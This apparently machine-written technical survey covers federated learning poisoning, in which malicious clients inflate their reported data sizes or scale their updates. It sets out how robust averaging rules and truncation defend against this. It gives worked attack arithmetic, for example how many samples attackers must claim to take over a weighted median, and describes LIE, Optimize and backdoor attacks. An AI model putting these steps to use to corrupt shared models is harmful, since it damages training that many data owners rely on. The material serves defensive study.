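# Federated learning attacks that inflate claimed data sizes, and defences that weigh clients by data size

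## How federated learning weighs clients by data size, and how clients can poison it

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them into a shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method under this name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. What people type and photograph is useful for training keyboard and photo apps, but much of it is private.

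Federated learning usually averages the clients' updates, giving more weight to clients with more data. The server cannot see the data, so it relies on each client to report how much it has. A client that overstates its data size gains undue influence, and if its update is harmful, the harm grows with the size it claims. Ignoring the reports would often make the shared model worse, because honest clients hold very different amounts of data.

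### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server sends the current model's parameters, a long list of numbers, to a random sample of clients. Each sampled client improves the model on its own data by gradient descent. For each small batch of training samples, it computes the gradient and uses it to move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. After one or a few passes through its data, the client sends back its update g, the total change it made to the parameters. The server averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model.

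The server also needs each client's data size q, the number of training samples the client holds. In *Towards Federated Learning With Byzantine-Robust Client Weighting* (Portnoy, Tirosh and Hendler, 2020), the server collects these sizes once, before training starts. In *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022), clients send a data size with every update.

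Clients do a lot of computation between reports because communication is the bottleneck. In their largest experiment, McMahan and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in social-network posts. They grouped 10 million posts by author, which gave more than 500,000 clients, and drew 200 clients for each round. The model reached 10.5% accuracy after 35 rounds, compared with 820 rounds when each client computed only one gradient per round.

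Their averaging rule goes by the name FedAvg, for federated averaging. With n clients in the round it reads

g = (q₁g₁ + q₂g₂ + … + qₙgₙ) / (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

so that client i has the aggregation weight qᵢ / (q₁ + … + qₙ), its share of all the data in the round. The weight depends on the company. A client with 900 samples has a weight of 0.9 next to a single client with 100, and 0.1 as one of ten clients its own size. (The original pseudocode divides by the data of all clients, including those that sat the round out. Yi and colleagues divide by the data of the clients whose updates they use, which makes the weights add up to one.)

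### Why the weights follow data size

One reason to weight clients by data size is that it preserves the natural goal of training on pooled data, which is to minimise the average error over all samples. A client with nine times as many samples as another contributes nine times as many terms to that average. When each client computes one gradient over all its data, the size-weighted average of these gradients equals the gradient over the pooled data. McMahan and colleagues built FedAvg up from this identity, which no longer holds exactly once clients take several steps on their own.

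The other reason to weigh clients by data size is that honest updates from larger clients are less noisy. Suppose all clients draw their samples from the same distribution, and the gradient on a single sample has variance σ² around the true mean. An honest update that averages q such gradients then has variance σ²/q. Yi and colleagues prove a related bound for whole updates, showing that the expected distance between an honest update and the true mean shrinks at least as fast as 1/√q.

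If honest clients send independent updates and the server gives client i the weight pᵢ, the variance of the average is the sum of pᵢ²σ²/qᵢ over all clients. Among weights that add up to one, those proportional to the sample counts qᵢ make this variance smallest, and it then equals σ² divided by the total number of samples.

Suppose two clients have 900 and 100 samples, and σ² = 1. Size weighting gives a variance of 0.9²/900 + 0.1²/100 = 0.001, the same as pooling all 1,000 samples. Equal weighting gives 0.5²/900 + 0.5²/100, or about 0.0028, the same as averaging only 360 samples. Even using the large client alone would be better than equal weighting, with a variance of 1/900, or about 0.0011.

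Equal weighting loses little when clients have similar amounts of data. For two clients with 550 and 450 samples, the same calculation makes it worth 990 samples out of 1,000. Portnoy and colleagues therefore consider ignoring data sizes viable when the sizes are mostly even. Equal weighting loses more when sizes are long-tailed, with most clients holding very little data and a few holding a great deal. One of the original FedAvg test sets has this shape because it treats every speaking role in Shakespeare's plays as a client, and many roles have only a few lines. Yi and colleagues imitate such tails with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the data size follows a bell curve. They divide MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, among 3,025 clients with an average of about 20 images each. The largest client holds 6,820 images, but under equal weights it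 would count only as much as a client with a single image.

All this assumes that honest updates are noisy but right on average. In *One-shot Distributed Learning via Weighted Averaging with Server-side Information*, Tepavčević, Jakovetić and Savić (2026) worked out what happens when updates are biased, for a setting in which each client fits a complete model and the server averages the models only once. If the clients only estimate how often a yes-or-no event occurs, the size-weighted average equals the pooled estimate exactly, however many clients share the data. Many other models are biased when fitted to small samples, so clients with little data all err in the same direction, and averaging does not remove the shared error.

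Tepavčević and colleagues also measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As they split 32,768 samples among more clients, the accuracy of the size-weighted model fell from 85.59% with two clients to 80.66% with 512. A model that the server trained alone on 8,192 samples of its own was three percentage points more accurate than the 512-client model. Repeated rounds can reduce the problem, because clients then keep correcting a common model. Still, σ²/q describes only the noise in a small client's update, not other flaws the update may have.

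### Clients whose data differ

The variance argument also holds only if the clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client's samples are drawn independently from the same distribution. McMahan and colleagues call all other data non-IID, and they expect clients' data to normally be non-IID because one person's phone reflects that person's habits. To test an extreme case, they sorted the MNIST digits by label and distributed them in blocks, so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. With non-IID data, the weights still control noise, but they also determine whose data the model fits.

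In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025), Baykara, Pandey and colleagues treated four public collections of brain recordings as four hospitals. The patients ranged from newborns to adults, and one collection, CHB-MIT, held 77% of the examples. The model had to tell the hour before a seizure from normal activity, so guessing would score about 50%. They compared three methods: weighting the hospitals by data size, weighting them equally, and weighting them equally while each trains on a random 10,000 of its examples at a time.

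| Test accuracy (%) | Examples held | Size weights | Equal weights | Equal weights, equal subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHB-MIT | 2,757,911 | 89.0 | 82.6 | 81.5 |
| Siena | 363,775 | 58.9 | 68.5 | 76.6 |
| NCH | 275,922 | 50.6 | 55.4 | 68.7 |
| Helsinki | 202,261 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 81.7 |
| All test data pooled | | 80.8 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

Size weighting does best on the pooled test data, but three quarters of that data comes from CHB-MIT. For two of the four hospitals, the size-weighted model is no better than chance. Equal weights help them surprisingly little, and the last column suggests why. A hospital that processes ten times as many examples in a round takes about ten times as many training steps, and clients that take more steps send longer updates, as Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*. Data size therefore affects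 the FedAvg average through both the weight and the length of the update, while a false claim about data size changes only the weight.

Gwardys and colleagues compared the two weightings more directly, keeping the length of the server's step equal. Equal weights beat size weights by 0.96 percentage points on CIFAR-10, split unevenly among 20 clients with different mixes of classes, and by 1.37 points on a set of pet photographs in 37 classes. These are small federations in which every client took part in every round, and the pet experiment left a fifth of the training data unused, so the second figure may be unreliable. But the results show that the weights with the least noise need not give the most accurate model when the data are non-IID. With thousands of clients and much longer tails, however, Yi and colleagues found that rules that use data sizes performed better on non-IID data too.

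### How a client can poison the model

McMahan and colleagues mention clients that "send corrupted updates" but leave them outside the scope of their work. In a poisoning attack, a client deliberately interferes with training to make the shared model wrong. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks by where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data on the clients it controls and then lets training run as usual. In model poisoning, it alters the update directly, which gives it far more freedom.

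Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse on all inputs, until nobody can use it. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images with a certain pattern of pixels in one corner, while the model works normally on other inputs. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) uses "data poisoning" as another name for backdoors. Most of the experiments on false data sizes concern untargeted attacks.

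A plain weighted average does not resist model poisoning. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) restates the short proof that a client with weight α can cancel the other clients' contribution and substitute any result it likes, if it knows what they will send and scales its own update up by 1/α. For the client with 100 samples out of 1,000, the factor is ten. An update that large is conspicuous, and from 2017 on researchers proposed robust averaging rules that discard or dampen outliers. Attackers then looked for updates that do damage without standing out. Three attacks recur in the experiments on data size.

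Label flipping, a form of data poisoning, is the simplest attack. Each malicious client uses a fixed rule to replace every label in its training data with a wrong one, then trains as usual on the result. With images of the ten digits, for example, a 0 is relabelled as a 9 and a 1 as an 8. Fang and colleagues found the attack weak against robust aggregation rules. With 20 malicious clients out of 100, it often raised the error rate by only one or two percentage points.

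The attack of Baruch and colleagues, which later papers abbreviate as LIE, keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. The attacker estimates that spread from the data on its own clients and shifts its updates away from the mean by no more than some honest clients deviate. The shift is small, but all malicious clients make the same shift in every round. When the attacker controlled a fifth of the clients, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%.

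Fang and colleagues treat choosing the malicious update as an optimisation problem, and Yi and colleagues call this attack Optimize. In each round, the attacker estimates which way the shared model would move if every client were honest, then pushes it as hard as possible in the opposite direction without the averaging rule discarding the malicious updates. Against one robust rule, the attack raised the error rate on MNIST from 11% to 75%, with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and no knowledge of the honest clients' data.

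None of these attacks changes the data size a client reports. Both Baruch and colleagues and Fang and colleagues studied averages that weigh every client equally, so claiming more data would not have given a client more influence. FedAvg weighs each client by its data size, which the client itself reports. As long as the data are private, the server can hardly get this number any other way, because it never sees the training samples and so cannot count them. Some designs hide even each client's count from the server. When Baykara and colleagues put their recordings on a common scale, each hospital adds a random number to its sample count before sending it, and these random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total.

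According to Portnoy and colleagues, work on malicious clients before 2020 either left out data sizes or assumed that the server knew the right weights in advance. Reporting a false data size has two effects that a false update alone cannot have. It changes the goal of training, as *Local Data Quantity-Aware Weighted Averaging for Federated Learning with Dishonest Clients* (2025) points out, because the server now minimises an average error that gives one client's data too much weight. It also raises α, so a smaller and less conspicuous update can do the same damage.

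## 2017 to 2019: robust averaging rules that ignored data sizes or trusted them

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers proposed several averaging rules to limit the harm from malicious clients, mainly from false updates. They called such clients Byzantine, a distributed computing term for participants that may send anything, through fault or malice. Krum, Multi-Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan are size-ignoring rules, which count every client equally, so a client gains nothing by claiming more data. Norm bounding, RFA and AFA are size-trusting rules, which weigh clients by their claimed data sizes without checking them. This division follows Yi and colleagues.

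### Krum and Multi-Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, started from the proof that a single client can dictate the result of any fixed weighted average. They looked for a rule that instead picks one update near the centre of the others. One obvious rule, picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest, withstands one Byzantine client but not two. One attacker sends an update so extreme that it drags the average of all updates far from the honest ones, and an accomplice sends exactly that average. No point has a smaller sum of squared distances to the updates than their average, so the server picks the accomplice's update.

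Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. Suppose the server receives n updates, at most f of them Byzantine. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. The server uses the update with the lowest total as the shared update and discards the rest. With 50 clients and at most five attackers, each total covers the 43 nearest neighbours.

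The proof requires n to be greater than 2f + 2. An honest update has f + 1 non-neighbours, and at least one of them is honest because at most f clients are Byzantine. All the honest update's neighbours are therefore at least as close to it as some other honest update is. If the rule selects a malicious update, that update's total is no higher than an honest one's, so it cannot lie far from the honest updates either. The server has to choose f in advance, and Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) count this as an obstacle to using such rules in practice in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*.

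Krum ignores data sizes, but its convergence guarantee holds only if each client has enough data. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest updates come from the same distribution and have small errors relative to the true gradient. With 50 clients, including five attackers, the true gradient must be more than 12.6 times as long as the typical error in one client's update. If the error of a gradient computed on one sample is as long as the gradient itself, each client has to average over at least 160 samples. In a long-tailed federation, most clients hold far fewer. The condition also fails for every client once the model is nearly trained and the gradient becomes small, so the proof shows only that the model reaches a region where the loss surface is almost flat.

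Krum also discards every client's update but one. Blanchard and colleagues suggested running it repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, and averaging the m selected updates with equal weights. They sketched a proof for this version but not for one that needs less computation, in which the server computes the totals once and averages the m updates with the lowest totals. Practitioners came to prefer this second version, known as Multi-Krum, to Krum long before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

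Bareilles and colleagues measure a rule's robustness by its worst-case error, defined as the squared distance between the rule's result and the mean of the honest updates, divided by the variance of those updates. With 50 clients, five of them attackers, their formulas put this error between 0.5 and 2.6 for a Multi-Krum that averages 45 updates, and between 1.1 and 6.6 for Krum. No rule can guarantee an error below 0.125. Because the two ranges overlap, the formulas don't show which rule is more robust in this case, and the preference for Multi-Krum is still based on experiments. The mean in the definition counts every honest client equally, however much data it holds.

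### Median, trimmed mean and Bulyan

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each model parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values that clients propose for a parameter and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it drops a fixed fraction of the values at each end and averages the rest. With 50 clients and a fraction of 0.1, it drops the five highest and five lowest values and averages the other 40. If there are at most five attackers, any malicious value that remains lies between two honest ones.

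Their analysis assumes that every client holds the same number of samples q. If a fraction b of the clients is Byzantine, the error of the trimmed mean is then of the order of

b/√q + 1/√(nq)

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The term 1/√(nq) is the ordinary noise of training on nq samples, and b/√q is the damage that attackers can do by hiding within the spread of honest updates. Yin and colleagues prove that no rule can do better on strongly convex problems, in which the error surface is shaped like a bowl. The median has an extra error of order 1/q, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean, and averages over few samples tend to be more skewed. This extra term matters most for clients with little data. When data sizes differ, the smallest clients also send the most scattered values, which gives an attacker more room to hide.

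El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced Bulyan in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018), after finding a weakness in rules such as Krum that compare whole updates by distance. This distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences over all parameters. In a model with a million parameters, two honest updates that differ by one unit in each parameter are therefore 1,000 units apart. An attacker can change a single parameter by hundreds of units, and the resulting update will still be no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other.

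Bulyan filters updates by distance, then filters the values of each parameter. With n clients, f of them attackers, the server first applies Krum or a similar rule repeatedly until it has selected n − 2f updates. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. With 50 clients and five attackers, it selects 40 updates and averages 30 values per parameter. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, or 23 for five attackers.

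### Norm bounding

Size-trusting rules keep FedAvg's weights and try to limit harmful updates in other ways. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) limits the norm, or length, of each update. The server sets a bound M and shrinks any longer update to length M without changing its direction. The paper assumes that the attacker knows M and always stays within it.

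They tested the defence on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 clients per round. The attacker controlled one client in every round and tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy on other images. A bound of 5 did not stop it by itself, but adding a little random noise to the updates helped. But Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had found in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that bounds and noise strict enough to stop their backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

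Sun and colleagues include clients' data sizes in their formula for the ordinary average but not for the clipped average. Yi and colleagues treat this clipping method, norm bounding, as a rule that trusts claimed data sizes, and find that its accuracy falls as attackers inflate those sizes.

### RFA, the weighted geometric median

RFA, short for robust federated aggregation, replaces the average with a geometric median. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, define it as the point z that minimises

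q₁‖z − g₁‖ + q₂‖z − g₂‖ + … + qₙ‖z − gₙ‖

where ‖z − gᵢ‖ is the distance from z to the update of client i. (They apply the rule to the clients' complete models, which comes to the same thing, because all clients start the round from the same model.) The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances, so an update twice as far away pulls on it twice as hard. In the geometric median, every update pulls with a force equal to its data size, however far away it is.

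The server approximates this point in steps, because no formula gives it directly. Each step takes a weighted average of the updates, with client i's weight proportional to qᵢ divided by the distance between gᵢ and the current estimate. Updates far from the estimate therefore have less influence. Three steps were usually enough. Because each step is a weighted average, RFA works with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server learn only the clients' combined result. RFA needs about three times as much communication as FedAvg.

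Pillutla and colleagues tested RFA on handwritten characters from 1,000 writers and on Shakespeare's plays, where the data sizes of the 628 roles ranged from 90 to 70,600. In one attack, the malicious clients chose updates that would turn the weighted average into its opposite. FedAvg diverged in all but one of these tests, while RFA kept converging. When some clients instead trained on corrupted data, RFA was clearly more robust than FedAvg for a simple linear model, but the two reached about the same accuracy for neural networks.

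RFA's threat model excludes false data sizes. Corrupted clients may send any update, but they must follow the aggregation procedure faithfully, which includes computing their own weights correctly. Secure aggregation hides each client's weight as well as its update, so the server could not spot an implausible size. Pillutla and colleagues show that no rule built only from averages computed by secure aggregation can withstand clients that also cheat during aggregation, and they suggest secure hardware as a remedy.

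### AFA, adaptive federated averaging

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019) argued that Krum, Bulyan and the median can be inefficient when some clients hold much more data than others. They proposed AFA, which gives client i a weight proportional to pᵢqᵢ, where pᵢ is the server's estimate of how often the client sends good updates and qᵢ is the client's reported data size.

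In each round, the server averages all the clients' models with these weights. It then computes the cosine similarity between each client's model and the average, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. If the mean of the similarities is below their median, some clients are unusually far from the average, and the server drops those whose similarity is more than a set number of standard deviations below the median. If the mean is above the median, some clients are suspiciously close to the average, perhaps because colluding attackers have pulled it towards themselves, and the server drops those whose similarity is too far above the median. It recomputes the average and repeats the test with a looser threshold until it drops no more clients.

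The estimate pᵢ starts at one half, rises when the client passes this test and falls when it fails. Once the probability that pᵢ is below one half reaches 95%, the server stops selecting the client. AFA needs no advance estimate of the number of attackers, but it assumes that they are fewer than half of the clients in a round. It also needs less computation than Krum, because the server compares each client with one average instead of every other client.

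### How much weight a false claim gains

In a round with 50 clients that each hold 20 samples, five malicious clients that report truthfully have 100 of the 1,000 samples and 10% of the weight. If each of the five claims 200 samples, together they have 1,000 of the 1,900 reported samples and 53% of the weight. If each claims 2,000, they have 10,000 of 10,900, or 92%, and each honest client's weight falls from 2% to less than 0.2%.

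In general, let the honest clients hold H samples in total, and let m attackers each claim x samples. The attackers' share of the weight is

s = mx / (H + mx)

and solving for x gives the claim they need to reach a share s:

x = sH / (m(1 − s))

With H = 900 and m = 5, the attackers must each claim 180 samples to get half the total weight, 1,620 to get 90%, and 17,820 to get 99%. A single attacker among 50 clients would have to claim 980 samples to get half. The ratio of malicious to honest weight, s/(1 − s), is proportional to the claim. It is 1 to 9 when the five attackers are truthful, 10 to 9 when they claim ten times as much, and 100 to 9 when they claim a hundred times as much.

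Such claims may not look absurd in Yi and colleagues' MNIST federation, where clients also average about 20 images but the largest honest client has 6,820.

### Half the weight instead of half the clients

An unweighted median withstands malicious clients as long as they are fewer than half. A median weighted by data size withstands them as long as they have less than half the total weight. To find the weighted median of one parameter, the server sorts the proposed values and adds up the data sizes from the lowest value upwards until it reaches half the total. Suppose the honest clients propose values between 0.9 and 1.1 and the five attackers propose −5. If the attackers claim 179 samples each, they account for 895 of 1,795 samples, and the weighted median is the lowest honest value. If they claim 181 each, they account for 905 of 1,805, and the weighted median is −5.

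Trimming by weight fails too. If the attackers all propose the lowest value, a trimmed mean that removes 10% of the weight at each end removes them completely when they report their data sizes truthfully. When they claim 200 samples each, it removes only 190 of their 1,000 claimed samples, along with 190 samples from honest clients at the other end. The attackers then hold 810 of the remaining 1,520 samples, or 53%.

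The geometric median has the same limit. If attackers with more than half the weight all send the same update, RFA returns exactly that update. Moving z away from it increases the attackers' part of the sum by the distance moved times their total claimed data size. The move reduces the honest clients' part by at most the same distance times the honest total, which is smaller, so the sum is smallest at the attackers' update.

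RFA's protection weakens gradually as the attackers' share of the weight rises towards half. Pillutla and colleagues use a classical bound on how far the geometric median can lie from any chosen point, such as the mean of the honest updates. If the attackers have a share s of the weight, this distance is at most 2(1 − s)/(1 − 2s) times the distance from the chosen point to the farthest honest update. The table applies the bound to the five attackers. It also shows how long their updates would have to be to cancel the honest clients' updates in a plain weighted average, if the honest clients' average update has length 1.

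| Claim per attacker | Attackers' share of weight | Length needed to cancel honest clients | RFA's worst-case distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (true) | 10% | 9 | 2.25 |
| 120 | 40% | 1.5 | 6 |
| 170 | 49% | 1.06 | 36 |
| 200 | 53% | 0.9 | no limit |
| 2,000 | 92% | 0.09 | no limit |

Pillutla and colleagues define the level of corruption by weight, so their theory is correct as stated, but it only helps a server that knows the true weights. Their proof that RFA converges also assumes that all clients have equal weights and identically distributed data.

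AFA is harder to judge because its median counts each client equally, whatever its data size. Attackers with 92% of the weight pull the average close to their own models, so their similarities to it are close to 1 and those of honest clients are lower. If the 45 honest clients all had the same similarity, the five attackers would lie 3.3 standard deviations above the median, far enough for a strict threshold to remove them. Malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones would be much harder to separate, and if they pass the test, their false sizes count in full. The estimate pᵢ does little to correct this, because it lies between one half and one for clients that have never failed the test and so can change their relative weights by at most a factor of two.

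### Inflating a claim or scaling up an update

A client contributes its weight times its update to the average, so it can do more damage by increasing either. The older method is to divide the update by the client's weight, which makes the update larger. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that statistics on the lengths of updates may expose such a client, and norm bounding stops the method directly.

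Inflating the claimed data size doesn't change the length of the update, so a norm check does not detect it. Unlike scaling up the update, it also shrinks the honest clients' contribution. If the five attackers in the table report their true data sizes, they need updates nine times as long as the honest average to cancel it. If they claim 200 samples each, updates slightly shorter than the honest average are enough. But the attackers' combined weight cannot exceed one, so five attackers who start with 10% of the weight can increase their contribution at most tenfold through false claims alone, whereas scaling has no such limit.

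Clients can combine the two methods, and even a small false claim can make a carefully chosen norm bound ineffective. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a malicious client with 100 of the round's 3,000 images has a weight of 1/30. With a norm bound of 3, it can move the shared model by at most 0.1. If the server weighs the clipped updates by data size and the client claims 171 images, its weight rises to about 1/18 and it can move the model by 0.167. A truthful client could move the model that far with a bound of 5, which did not stop the attack. With a claim of 2,900 images, the client would have half the weight and could move the model by 1.5.

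### A cap on weights to protect privacy

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) included a way to limit clients' weights, but used it to protect privacy. The aim was to train a language model without revealing whether any particular person's data had been used. Differential privacy requires the trained model to be statistically almost the same with or without that person's data. To achieve this, the server adds enough random noise to the average to hide the largest contribution that one client could make.

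Both the length of a client's update and its weight therefore need a limit. The server clips the update to a maximum length, as in norm bounding, and gives a client with q samples the weight

min(q/c, 1)

where c is a cap that the server chooses. Below the cap, the weight grows in proportion to the data size, and further samples add nothing. The effect on the relative weights is the same as cutting every data size above c down to c. With enough users, McMahan and colleagues trained private language models almost as accurate as ordinary ones, at the price of more computation.

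The same cap also limits how much weight a client can gain by overstating its data size. With c = 40, the server counts each of the five attackers' claims of 2,000 samples as 40, which cuts their combined share of the weight from 92% to 18% (200 of 1,100). But an honest client with 6,820 images also counts as having only 40. The cap bounds each client separately, as privacy requires, so the attackers' combined share still depends on how many there are and how much data the honest clients hold. In 2020, Portnoy and colleagues proposed truncation as a defence against false data sizes, and chose the threshold to limit the share of a whole group.

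## 2020: the false data size as an attack, and truncation as the first defence

Portnoy and Hendler (2020), in *Towards Realistic Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, were the first to study false data sizes as an attack and to propose a defence. They later revised and retitled the paper with Yoav Tirosh, and the final version appeared in a journal (Portnoy et al., 2022). Their defence is truncation, in which the server lowers every claimed data size above a threshold U to U before training starts. The server then uses the truncated sizes as weights in any chosen averaging rule.

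The server calculates the threshold from the claimed sizes so that no small group of clients can have more than a chosen share of the weight.

### A limit on attackers does not limit their weight

Most work on malicious clients assumes that they make up at most a fraction α of all clients. Rules that weigh clients by data size also require that malicious clients hold at most a fraction α* of the total weight. For a weighted median, α* must be below one half.

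The first assumption does not imply the second, because even a single attacker can claim enough data to get almost all the weight. Portnoy and colleagues therefore call the second assumption unattainable in practice. Some later theory still relies on it. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) measures an attack by the attackers' share of the clients or their share of the samples, whichever is larger, and requires both to be small.

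Portnoy and colleagues keep only the first assumption and change the sizes until the second one holds. They define the maximal weight proportion (mwp) as the largest share of the weight that any group of αK clients can have, where K is the number of all clients. With the sizes sorted so that q₁ is the largest, and t = αK,

mwp = (q₁ + … + qₜ) / (q₁ + … + q_K)

If this share is at most α*, the attackers' share cannot exceed α*, whichever clients they control. The condition covers both clients that lie about their data size and large clients that really hold the data they claim.

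Lowering the threshold U lowers the mwp of the truncated sizes. When U is low enough that all clients count equally, the mwp is α, so a suitable threshold exists whenever α* is at least α. Portnoy and colleagues use the largest suitable threshold, U*, because it preserves the most information about the sizes.

### Finding the threshold

The server first tries the claimed sizes themselves as thresholds, from the largest down, until one of them satisfies the condition. U* then lies between that size and the next larger one. Anywhere in this interval, the threshold cuts the same clients. The combined size of the t largest clients is therefore a + bU, where b is the number of cut clients among them and a is the total size of the others. The size of the whole federation is likewise c + dU. Setting (a + bU)/(c + dU) equal to α* and solving for U gives

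U* = (a − cα*) / (dα* − b)

which the server rounds down to a whole number.

Suppose nine honest clients hold 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 8 and 20 samples, 40 in total, and a tenth client claims 10 million. If the server trusts the claim, that client gets 99.9996% of the weight. Let α* be 50%.

A server designed for at most one attacker sets α = 10%. With a threshold of 20, the liar has 20 of 60 samples, or a third, so U* must be above 20. A threshold above 20 cuts only the liar's claim, so the liar's share is U/(40 + U), which reaches one half at U* = 40.

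To guard against up to two attackers, the server sets α = 20% and has to limit the two largest clients, which are the liar and the honest client with 20 samples. A threshold of 20 leaves them 40 of 60 samples, which is more than the allowed half, and a threshold of 8 leaves them 16 of 36, which is less. For a threshold U between 8 and 20, their share is 2U/(20 + 2U), which reaches one half at U* = 10. At that threshold, the honest client with 20 samples counts as having only 10. The table continues the calculation for higher values of α.

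| α | U* | Honest samples that count | Liar's share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 40 of 40 | 50% |
| 20% | 10 | 30 of 40 | 25% |
| 30% | 4 | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| 40% | 2 | 14 of 40 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 1 | 9 of 40 | 10% |

At α = 10%, truncation leaves every honest client's data size unchanged, but the liar still gets exactly half the weight, so a weighted median can return the liar's value. A threshold of 39 would avoid the tie by reducing the liar's share to 39/79, or 49.4%. At α = 50%, all clients count equally, so truncation ignores data size.

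When the server has no good estimate of α, Portnoy and colleagues suggest plotting U* against α and choosing a point on the curve. Their algorithm computes the whole curve in one pass through the sorted sizes.

They also prove that no other way of lowering the sizes satisfies the condition while removing fewer claimed samples than truncation. But this count includes both real and invented samples, and honest clients can lose weight even when nobody lies. If the tenth client truthfully reports one sample, the two largest clients hold 28 of the 41 samples. With α = 20%, U* is then 6, so the clients with 20 and 8 samples both count as having 6. These two clients lose more than when the tenth client lied, because the liar took one of the two places in the group that the server has to limit.

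### Estimating the threshold from a sample of clients

Collecting every client's size can be impractical in a federation of millions of phones, where the server may not even know how many clients there are. Portnoy and colleagues therefore give a test that needs only k randomly chosen clients. The server truncates their sizes at a candidate threshold U and computes

α(A + ε₂) / (M − ε₃)

Here M is the mean of the k truncated sizes, and A is the mean of the largest slightly fewer than αk of them. Without the safety margins ε₂ and ε₃, the expression estimates the maximal weight proportion from the sample. If the full expression is at most α*, the threshold is safe for the whole federation with probability at least 1 − δ, where the server chooses δ.

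The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of a random sample is likely to lie from the true mean. The inequality gives

ε₃ = U√(ln(3/δ) / 2k)

and a similar expression for ε₂, with roughly the size of the top group in place of k. The published theorem has a double logarithm, ln ln(3/δ), in both margins, which does not follow from the inequality and makes them too small. For δ = 5%, the printed margins are about 40% smaller than the correct ones.

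Because the margins grow with U, the test needs a large sample when the threshold is far above the average size. For example, if U is 200, the mean truncated size is 20 and δ is 5%, then ε₃ is 9 (almost half the mean) with 1,000 sampled clients and 0.9 with 100,000.

### How truncation changes the goal of training

Truncation lowers the weight of the largest clients and raises the relative weight of the others, so training no longer minimises the average error over all samples. In the example with α = 20%, the client with 20 samples holds half of the honest clients' data but gets only a third of their combined weight (10 of 30).

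Portnoy and colleagues state a theorem that bounds how much truncation changes the training objective. The bound has one term for clients above the threshold U and one for clients below it, whose relative weight rises. Their proof replaces each truncated client's weight, U divided by the sum of the truncated sizes, with the smaller number 1/K. This can make the bound smaller than the actual difference. Take two clients with sizes 1 and 3, average errors of 3 and 1, and a threshold of 2. The weighted average error is 1.5 before truncation and 5/3 after it, a difference of 1/6, but the printed bound is zero.

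A simpler bound does hold. The goal changes by at most the share of weight that truncation moves between clients, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest client errors. In the two-client case, truncation moves 1/12 of the weight and the errors differ by 2, which gives exactly 1/6. When all clients have similar data, a model's errors on them are also similar, so truncation hardly changes the goal. The change can be large if the clients whose sizes are truncated have unusual data.

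Both versions compare truncation with the objective based on the claimed sizes, including false ones. When a client claims 10 million samples, the defence is meant to move far from that objective.

Portnoy and colleagues also adapt the convergence proof of Yin and colleagues for the trimmed mean. The resulting error bound is proportional to U/(m̃√m), apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, where m is the smallest client's data size and m̃ is the same size after truncation. U cannot be smaller than m̃, so the bound is lowest when the two are equal and all clients therefore have equal weights. The proof shows that training with truncated sizes converges, but any reason to prefer truncation to ignoring data sizes has to come from the experiments.

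### The experiments

Portnoy and colleagues used two tasks with very uneven data sizes. In the first, a model learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client. In the second, a small neural network learned to recognise the 60,000 MNIST digits, divided among 100 clients. The researchers drew these clients' data sizes from a log-normal distribution in which one standard deviation multiplies the size by about 30, then adjusted them to total 60,000. All 100 clients took part in every MNIST round, while each Shakespeare round used a random sample of clients.

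They tested three averaging rules: the mean, the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest 10% of values. They tried each rule with data sizes trusted, truncated (α = 10%, α* = 50%) or ignored.

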